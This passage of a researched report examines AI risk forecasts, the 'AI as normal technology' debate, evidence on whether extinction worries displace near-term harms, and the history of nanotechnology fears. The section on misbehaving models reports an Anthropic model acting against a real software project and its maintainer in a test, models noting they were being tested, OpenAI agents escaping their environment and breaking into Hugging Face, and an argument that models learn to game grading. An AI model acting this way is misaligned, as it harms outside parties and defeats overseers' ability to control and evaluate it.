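| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In an earlier round, the experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, as AIgazine reported.

A 2026 study produced far higher figures. It asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, in several rounds so that they could reconsider. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. With practical countermeasures, only five stayed above 10%, according to the University of Queensland (2026). "Catastrophic" here also covers financial and social harm, such as an authoritarian takeover, so these figures can't be compared directly with the panel's 1% chance of mass death.

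The 27% of American voters who told Jain's pollster that extinction was likely put the risk well above the median expert's estimate. By the experts' standard they worry too much, but the far larger number of people who are merely "concerned" about extinction do not. The public is less worried than the experts about a smaller disaster. When the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

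### Forecasts against results

Expert forecasts are a useful standard for judging public worry about AI only if they are accurate. Experts have often predicted that AI capabilities would arrive later than they did.

- In late 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel expected the best model to solve 33% of the hard problems in a programming benchmark by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so on one set of them, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* admits. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.
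- In 2025 a quarter of the panel gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, or helping to. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).
- In spring 2026 the panel's three groups expected the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five to reach between three and four hours by the end of the year. Before the survey had closed, a test of Anthropic's Mythos model gave 3 hours and 6 minutes.

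The last measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the 80% horizon grew at that pace from Mythos's result, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" may mean less than 80% of the time.

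Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that entrants in its contest for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. They also overestimated how much the public would care about AI, which counts against the view that the public is easily alarmed. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030, but when Epoch AI compared entrants who expected it by then with those who expected it later, the two groups had forecast 2025 about equally well. Accuracy over one year evidently doesn't show whose forecasts to trust for the next twenty years, let alone on extinction.

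### Faster progress and misbehaving models

METR had unusual access to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that its estimate was only 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

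Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The finding still matters for long-term risk, because Hawking's 2014 warning centered on machines that speed up the building of their successors. It falls far short of the runaway process he described, since people still direct the work and a doubling in speed doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with the company that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe.

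Models also misbehaved in ways that earlier writers had only imagined. During a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, an Anthropic model acted against a real software project and the person who maintained it. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that no harm resulted. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off some of its safeguards, so the test does not show how the product on sale would behave. Newer models did this less, but their output more often mentioned being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret. In a separate case that summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

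Thorstad had objected, in part, that the known cases of machines pursuing the wrong goal mostly involved very simple systems. These incidents answer that part of his objection, because they involved some of the most capable systems in the world, but not the rest, because nothing that happened in 2026 came anywhere near disempowering humanity.

Some of the people who know the technology best were more pessimistic. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, wrote in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He argued that training rewards models for high scores, and that they are learning to game the grading instead of helping people.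 Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Forbes Australia, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

These estimates are far above the panel's 1% by 2030, even in its rapid scenario. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, and the panel answered before the summer's incidents, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Christiano's argument about training deserves weight because others can examine and test it. His figure of three years is a personal judgement, like Irving's 50%.

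The early warnings look more accurate about timing than about severity. Powerful AI came sooner than the White House assumed in 2016, and even specialists were still being surprised ten years later. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led a survey of people in American national security, said that many of them had had to revise their predictions in the previous few months, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. This is a good reason to think early attention was not premature, but a much weaker reason to think catastrophe is likely, because a technology can arrive early and still prove controllable.

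### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, present the most developed sceptical view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the difference between inventing something and putting it to use. A new method must be made into a product, people must learn what it is good for, and organisations must rearrange their work around it. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign the buildings and not just replace the steam engine. The process is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed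 two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society will have time to respond, and that an AI system's power depends on what people allow it to do, however capable the system is.

They don't deny that machines may pursue the wrong goals, but they consider a resulting catastrophe speculative and would rather rely on ordinary safeguards, such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. They favor resilience, which means strengthening whatever an attacker or a faulty system might damage, instead of trying to restrict access to powerful models. In 2024 they had also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy because they rest only on opinion, with no past cases to count and no theory for calculating the chance, as astronomers can for an asteroid impact.

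Much of the news of 2026 is consistent with this picture. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks whose answers a computer can check, and most jobs are not like that. Klainerman argues that results from AI agents that improve themselves or discover new algorithms don't prove that general intelligence has begun to accelerate on its own. The Decoder reported that even a top model of early 2026 could read an analogue clock only about half the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4%, which is fast for a technology but not a sudden transformation.

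The argument that AI is adopted slowly is weakest for AI companies themselves. A hospital may take ten years to trust a program, but an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the day it finishes training, without approval from a regulator or customer. If METR is right about the cause of the speed-up, AI has spread fastest inside these companies, which is also where its spread matters most for long-term risk. The break-in at Hugging Face is a similar case, since a system can do damage outside the company that built it before anyone has decided to adopt it.

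Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded part of this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that a strong form of AGI, if built and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether that will happen soon. Seeing whether the acceleration METR measured spreads to work with no clear right answer, such as choosing which research to pursue, could help settle it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an early sign that the acceleration may spread, a comparison in which Anthropic's model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models. However, the comparison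 covers decisions inside one company, so it provides little evidence of how quickly work elsewhere will change.

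## The record of attention, money and law

Whether or not the forecasts are accurate, work on long-term risk could take money and time away from people whom AI is harming now. In late 2023 Erich Grunewald noticed that both sides made confident claims about this but almost nobody had checked them, so he gathered what evidence he could. He works in AI governance and acknowledges that his views are closer to those of people who worry about extinction than to those of their critics.

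### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

In spring 2023 the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement turned extinction into a news story. Grunewald looked for signs that present harms had suffered since then:

- **Policies.** President Biden's executive order dealt with present harms at length, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Britain's AI summit pointed the other way, since three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects close to extinction. Nobody knows what governments would have done without the warnings, and introducing a bill costs a legislator very little.
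- **Searches.** Google searches for critics such as Timnit Gebru, and for terms such as "algorithmic bias", mostly held steady or rose. So did interest in almost everything connected with AI.
- **Followers.** Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the extinction stories. But a public quarrel attracts followers to both sides, and followers don't pay for research or write laws.
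- **Funding.** The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants in 2023 to groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League. In November ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on present harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so a loss of interest might have appeared only later.
- **Environmentalism.** Rich countries turned to climate change after getting air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. Yet dirty air still contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and it might have fallen faster without a rival for attention.

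Grunewald also tried to estimate cause and effect from the search data. He assumed that general interest in AI drives searches for both extinction and present harms, and removed its influence. After this adjustment, when searches for extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 of a standard deviation and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. A rise of that size would move a typical week to about the 62nd percentile. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

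These estimates are fragile. They assume that nothing else affects both kinds of search, and a single televised hearing on bias and extinction would violate it. Most people who search for "copyright" aren't thinking about AI. The model also implies that interest in extinction makes people less likely to look up Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers worried about it, which is hard to believe.

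Grunewald calls each of the five strands of evidence weak but finds them persuasive together. Their combined weight is less than he suggests, because four of them come from the same few months, when ChatGPT was raising interest in every aspect of AI. They do rule out a collapse of interest in present harms.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call tea and coffee substitutes because people who drink more of one usually drink less of the other, and they call printers and ink complements because buying one gives people a reason to buy the other. Attention to long-term risk is a substitute for attention to near-term harm if more of the first leads to less of the second, with everything else unchanged, and a complement if it leads to more. The two could be complements if, for instance, a minister who hears about loss of control hires AI experts who then also notice biased software.

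Figures that rise together don't prove that two subjects are complements, since a popular new product can raise both. Three kinds of data would be more useful:

- Staff lists and grant records, which would show people or money moving from one subject to the other.
- Warnings given at random. A parliament could brief half its members on extinction, chosen by lot, and researchers could count how often each half later asked about fraud or bias.
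- A retreat from long-term risk. If the two are substitutes, present harms should gain when governments lose interest in extinction.

Several governments did lose interest in 2025, which makes a rough version of the last test possible.

Narayanan, the Princeton sceptic who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He now thinks the evidence doesn't support a distraction effect on either individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, or the coalitions that lobby governments. He also thinks that since 2023 the near-term and long-term coalitions have often benefited from each other, despite being unwilling to work together.

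### News coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, sorted 16,312 English-language articles that described some harm from AI. The articles came from 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. Each could fall under several headings.

| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Society, including lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
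| Law and rights, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Thinking and mental health, including over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environment | 1.9% |

Journalists evidently kept writing about present harms. Discrimination appeared in 13.0% of the articles. If every article on existential risk had replaced one on discrimination, discrimination would otherwise have appeared in about 20%, so it lost at most about a third of its coverage. The real loss must be smaller, since some of those articles would have covered something else or not been written. But the count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page 20, and it covers nearly three years with a single figure, so it can't show whether anything changed in spring 2023.

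It also leaves out most articles behind a paywall, and the language model that did the sorting made a fair number of mistakes.

Politics seems to explain which dangers news outlets cover better than a shortage of space does. Outlets on the right mentioned existential risk more often than those on the left (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and the environment less often, which is consistent with one topic displacing the other. But a separate six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found discrimination or toxic content in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets, compared with 24.9% from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets often meant bias against conservatives, or an image generator that drew America's founders as people of colour.

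*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that coverage focused more on danger after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" without saying which ones. Such an article could leave one reader worried about extinction and another about fraud, so it can't be counted as coverage of either long-term or near-term risks.

### Research papers and grants

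*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Papers on AI ethics stayed at roughly 5 to 7% of the total, though their number rose from 318 to 1,213.

Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics. The numbers don't support this if it means that less ethics research gets published, because the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled while the conferences almost tripled in size. Safety's larger share came mainly from areas of machine learning other than ethics. Ethics research might have grown even faster if safety had been less fashionable, but these figures can't show whether it would have.

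Silva has better evidence that safety researchers leave certain people out. Only 11% of safety papers mention direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it a central subject. Most safety frameworks that AI companies publish have the same gap. They set out what a company will do if a model becomes able to help build weapons or escape control, but usually not what the company will do if the model treats Black job applicants worse than white ones. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. The gap matters more as the safety field gains influence, because a government that copies such a framework will omit the same harms.

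Some of the gap reflects how separate the fields of AI safety and AI ethics are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers and found that 95.4% did not engage substantially with the other field, while 32 attacked it and 59 tried to connect the two. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that the links between the fields depended on a handful of people. Researchers who have never worked on bias can't abandon it for extinction risk, but a student choosing a subject or a university with one post to fill might still choose extinction risk over bias.

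Much of the money comes from separate sources as well. Open Philanthropy has been a leading funder of safety research, while the foundations behind the 2023 pledge mostly support work on democracy, labour and civil rights. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The money will fund art, education and security as well as work and democracy, so only part of it will go to the harms that concern critics of the extinction debate. It may also overlap with the earlier pledge. Still, two and a half years after the pause letter, these foundations were promising more for present concerns than before.

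### What legislators talk about

Time in parliament is more limited than space in newspapers, so one topic is more likely to displace another there. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026 for mentions of AI and work. Such speeches became more common every year but still made up less than 1% of the total in 2026. Among mentions of a proposed response, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% about training, and 2.3% about compensating workers who lose out. The study did not count speeches on extinction, but its figures suggest that protecting workers competes for attention mainly with economic growth.

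American states provide a cleaner test of whether talk of long-term risk keeps officials from dealing with present harms, because their AI committees have largely ignored such risk. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 18 reports that state committees had published. Discrimination appears in 61% of them and privacy in 44%. None discusses AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, a subject that comes up in 48% of the academic papers used for comparison. Even without that distraction, the committees wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, and many of their proposals were vague. One committee, for example, recommended only legal protection against "misuse of AI". In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry.

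Congress had heard more about long-term risk, but few members had taken it up. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 survey that used language models to find and score members' public statements, found about 20 who took AGI seriously. It found nothing substantial on AI from another 151. Members of both parties often talked about competition with China. The scores are noisy, as the survey states, but 20 members out of 535 are too few to have crowded out much else.

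Hearings would be a better measure of attention than statements, because committee time is limited. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, for signs of industry influence. A researcher could count how many minutes of the same testimony were spent on fraud, bias and extinction.

### Britain changes its focus twice

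In April 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a new taskforce to build up the country's own AI capability and encourage the use of safe models. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and studied the risks of the most advanced systems. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, and its original work on public services and British capability stayed with the ministry. Meanwhile, ministers disbanded two groups of outside advisers, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

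This timeline comes from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), which criticised the government for moving "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The government expected to spend about £400 million on the institute by the end of the decade. The committee's examples of work on other concerns included a £400,000 competition for fairer AI.

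The change is the best-documented case of long-term concerns displacing other priorities, but they mainly displaced the effort to get AI adopted. The committee asked first for "a more positive vision for the opportunities", and only then for more attention to near-term risks such as fraud, disinformation and discrimination. The minister, Viscount Camrose, said he had dissolved the advisory groups to make the government more agile, and the chief scientific adviser said only the rhetoric had changed. The spending partly supports her claim, since in 2023 the government also promised £1.4 billion for computing.

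The committee thought human extinction highly unlikely within ten years and warned that the subject must not distract ministers. But it also wanted compulsory tests for the riskiest models, and it was concerned that nobody had agreed on warning signs for a catastrophe that might kill more than a thousand people in Britain.

A ministry official had told the committee that the institute would examine "societal harms" and employ ethicists. In February 2025 the Labour government, elected the previous July, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and images of child abuse. The decision to put other dangers ahead of bias is the strongest British evidence for the distraction argument. It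 is also evidence against a simple version of that argument, because the institute gave more attention to fraud and child abuse, which are near-term harms. Relations with Washington may also have influenced the decision, since the announcement came three days after the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

The Paris summit was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The British organisers had explained beforehand that they were focusing on loss of control because it would endanger every country, whereas national governments and existing international bodies could deal with bias and lost jobs. So the programme alone doesn't show that Britain thought present harms were unimportant.

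At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. In Paris, in February 2025, safety was one theme among several, including work, culture and AI in the public interest. The large sums were for AI investment rather than safety, and President Macron announced €109 billion for French AI. US Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The closing statement called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign it, and Britain complained that it did not address national security enough.

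The Delhi summit of February 2026 had seven working groups, one of which dealt with safe and trusted AI. Others covered skills, inclusion and access to computing, which matter a great deal to poorer countries that had played little part at Bletchley. Indian companies announced very large investments in data centres.

If talk of extinction had been holding back action on present harms, these later summits should have produced such action. They did give more time to work and inclusion, but neither led to binding protection. Investment gained most from the shift away from extinction. This is only a rough test, because the governments that stopped talking about extinction also wanted less regulation in general, and summits seldom produce binding commitments.

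### Washington repeals both kinds of rule

President Biden's order of October 2023 addressed long-term and present concerns together. It set a reporting rule for the largest models, and it told federal agencies to protect workers and guard against discrimination in housing and public benefits. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office, in January 2025. His administration regarded such rules as barriers to innovation, as Migineishvili and colleagues recount.

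In July 2025 the administration's AI plan called for removing references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from official guidance on AI risk, but it also recommended research on controlling AI systems and tests of advanced models for dangers to national security. As in Britain, concerns about bias fared worse than concerns about dangerous capabilities. Fewer warnings about extinction would probably not have saved the guidance on diversity, because Republicans had been complaining about "woke" AI for years and the plan's main purpose was to beat China.

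Policymakers addressed other near-term harms in the same period. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

The administration also supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked rules on both biased hiring software and catastrophic risk. This gave the two camps a shared reason to oppose it. Musicians, child-safety campaigners, state attorneys general and people worried about loss of control all objected, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In this case, the near-term and long-term concerns each made the other easier to defend.

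### California's bills

California has considered more AI bills than Congress has passed. The table lists some of the most important from 2024 and 2025.

| Bill | Main concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophes caused by the largest models | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| AB 2930 (2024) | Discrimination by automated decisions | Stalled in the state Senate |
| 17 bills on generative AI (2024) | Deepfakes, actors' likenesses, labels, training data and other subjects | Newsom signed them |
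| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophes caused by the largest models | Newsom signed it |
| SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots and suicide | Newsom signed it |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Stricter limits on chatbots for children | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 7 (2025) | Software that disciplines or fires workers | Newsom vetoed it |

In 2024 the California legislature spent months on SB 1047 and still passed 17 bills on present harms. Newsom signed all 17 within about 30 days of vetoing SB 1047. Most were narrow, and several protected famous or sympathetic people, such as actors whose voices a studio might copy. A federal judge later struck down two laws on election deepfakes for reasons unrelated to long-term risk, in one case because the law restricted free speech.

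SB 53 became law in 2025 partly because it required less of developers than SB 1047. It makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Anthropic supported it. SB 243, which became law two weeks later, requires companion chatbots to direct users to help if they talk about suicide, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. Lawsuits by the parents of teenagers who had died made the bill more urgent. The two laws had different sponsors and supporters, and neither seems to have lost votes because of the other.

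Bills on discrimination and management by software failed in both years, and a successor to AB 2930 stalled in September 2025. Business lobbying explains this real gap better than the distraction argument does, though the failures are consistent with that argument too. SB 53 applies to a few rich developers, whereas a rule on hiring software would reach almost every large employer in the state, and employers opposed it. Job applicants did gain some protection outside the legislature in October 2025, when California's Civil Rights Council rules applying the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools took effect.

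### Congress and the regulators in 2026

By 2026, individual politicians commonly campaigned on both near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders warned in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and later proposed a halt to new data centres. On 3 September 2026 he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsored one bill to protect children from chatbots and another to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, as described in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

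Private conversations also mixed near-term and long-term concerns. At a House roundtable in April 2026, members asked about chatbots that handle sensitive government data and about fake pornography before turning to destruction (Office of Rep. Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). At another hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems (Transformer, *Washington is waking up to AGI*). Competition with China, usually an argument for developing AI faster, can also be a reason to worry about control.

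Events seem to have moved Congress more than arguments did. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributes that autumn's proposals to fears of losing control of advanced models after the summer's cyber incidents. Because those incidents had already happened, legislators who responded to them were no longer choosing a speculative danger over a real one.

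Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill is aimed almost entirely at the long-term concern. It has not become law, so it has only taken up time so far. A pause would also slow some of the job losses Sanders fears, though it might delay useful medical software.

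Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

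Overriding state law is the most direct way for a bill on catastrophic risk to harm people AI already affects. If Congress replaced only state rules on the largest models, it would override SB 53 but leave the law on companion chatbots in place. Broader wording could remove protections for children or job applicants without replacing them. Companies have an interest in broad wording because one federal rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state ones. Critics who suspect that talk of catastrophe helps companies escape other duties therefore have good reason to read the clause on state law closely, whatever Anthropic intended.

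In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission is relying on its long-standing power to punish unfair or deceptive practices, which it also uses against ordinary scams. If a company has misled customers about its safeguards, that power applies whether the failure exposed somebody's messages or let a model escape its test environment. The investigation may still leave the agency's lawyers less time to pursue fraud, such as scams that use cloned voices.

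## Earlier technologies that were feared early

The record on AI covers only a few years, which is too short to show how an early scare ends. Nanotechnology and recombinant DNA have longer histories. In both cases, well-informed people warned of a catastrophe before anyone could cause it, and it has not happened.

### Grey goo

Nanotechnology is the making and manipulation of things roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines of about that size that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would double 36 times in ten hours, producing over 68 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler noted that they would run out of chemicals long before then.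 The fear that escaped machines might consume all living things became known as "grey goo".

Drexler was enthusiastic about the technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much larger audience with an article in *Wired* in 2000. Two years later, Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a killer swarm of tiny machines.

In 2003 Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) thought he wanted eminent scientists to declare it safe and so "park" the controversy. The academies' report, published in July 2004, dealt with grey goo in an annex, because they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that tiny self-replicating machines were possible. It gave much more attention to nanoparticles,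 which companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen. A substance that is harmless in larger pieces may behave differently as very fine particles, which have more surface to react with and may get further into the body. The academies wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and factories to handle them as hazardous until more was known.

Corporate Watch concluded that the report vindicated those who had raised concerns. The report is also a good example for defenders of early attention, because a fear about imaginary machines helped prompt an inquiry into real products. But toxicologists already knew that fine particles could damage the lungs, so somebody would probably have raised the problem anyway. The follow-up was also patchy. The government declined to fund the research centre the academies had asked for, and five years later the Responsible Nano Forum's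 *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) still had 28 contributors discussing what remained undone. That same year the EU passed a law requiring cosmetics companies to label nano-sized ingredients.

### From "if" to "then"

By then philosophers had begun to argue about whether such speculation was a good use of their time. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, complains that discussions of future technology tend to lose their "if". They start with something that may be possible, such as a machine that reads thoughts, and move on to a consequence that seems to need attention now, such as the loss of mental privacy, as if the machine were certain to exist. His starkest example starts with the reasonable claim that if we could abolish ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. This easily turns into the charge that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is complicit in murder.

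One way to lose the "if" in a speculative claim is to extrapolate. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute by concentrating, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of one workshop projected from this that they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Another way is to shift the burden of proof. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption", so people should consider that such machines may arrive within 50 years. Nordmann answers that being unable to rule something out is not a reason to take it seriously. Price's rule puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss a risk when the possible harm is large enough.

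Nordmann also calls ethical concern a scarce resource. While ethicists debated thought-reading machines, he says, deep-brain stimulation was already relieving tremors and altering patients' moods. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first became convinced that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He doesn't object to far-fetched cases as thought experiments, as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts.

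Defenders of speculation replied that avoiding it would leave scientists without ethical guidance, and that it can be worth preparing for an unlikely outcome if it is bad enough. They thought ethicists should work wherever they can do the most good, whether or not the subject is speculative. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that this overlooks the other work ethicists give up to study speculative subjects. They counted more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics of nanotechnology, and thought too many were about distant devices and too few about things like remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how people deal with their doctors. They warned of the danger that nobody would question present developments, which is the distraction argument, and that worries about the most futuristic visions would "cast a shadow" on all current work, which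 is the public-alarm argument. People later applied both arguments to ChatGPT.

Once both sides accept that attention is limited, they disagree mainly about how much work on present problems the speculation displaced. Nordmann and Rip give examples of neglected subjects but do not measure the displacement. The philosophical dispute has continued. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* accepts extreme examples in moral philosophy, where principles may have to hold in every case, but finds them harder to justify in applied ethics. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, reply that judging all bioethics by its practical impact may stifle useful speculation.

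Some of Nordmann's examples now look more plausible than others. Nobody has abolished ageing or built Drexler's machines. But in 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The projection he mocked was too optimistic but not absurd. These implants decode attempts to speak, not thoughts in general, so he was right to insist on that distinction. Bostrom's 50 years end in 2056, and many experts now expect human-level AI before then.

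This is a serious problem for Nordmann's method, because he says critics don't need to work out which imagined futures are more plausible. Someone who followed this advice in 2007 would have had no reason to treat intelligent machines differently from immortality. However, he allows people to examine the visions behind research that is already funded. AI companies now spend enormous sums on building AGI, so AGI has become a legitimate subject by his own test.

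### Whether the public took fright

Social scientists began polling people about nanotechnology early, partly because genetically modified crops and other earlier technologies had met public opposition. *Nanotechnology and the Public* (Flagg, 2005) reviewed 20 studies, most of them from the few years after Joy's article and Crichton's novel. Fewer than half of Americans, Canadians and Britons had heard of nanotechnology, and about a fifth could define it at all.

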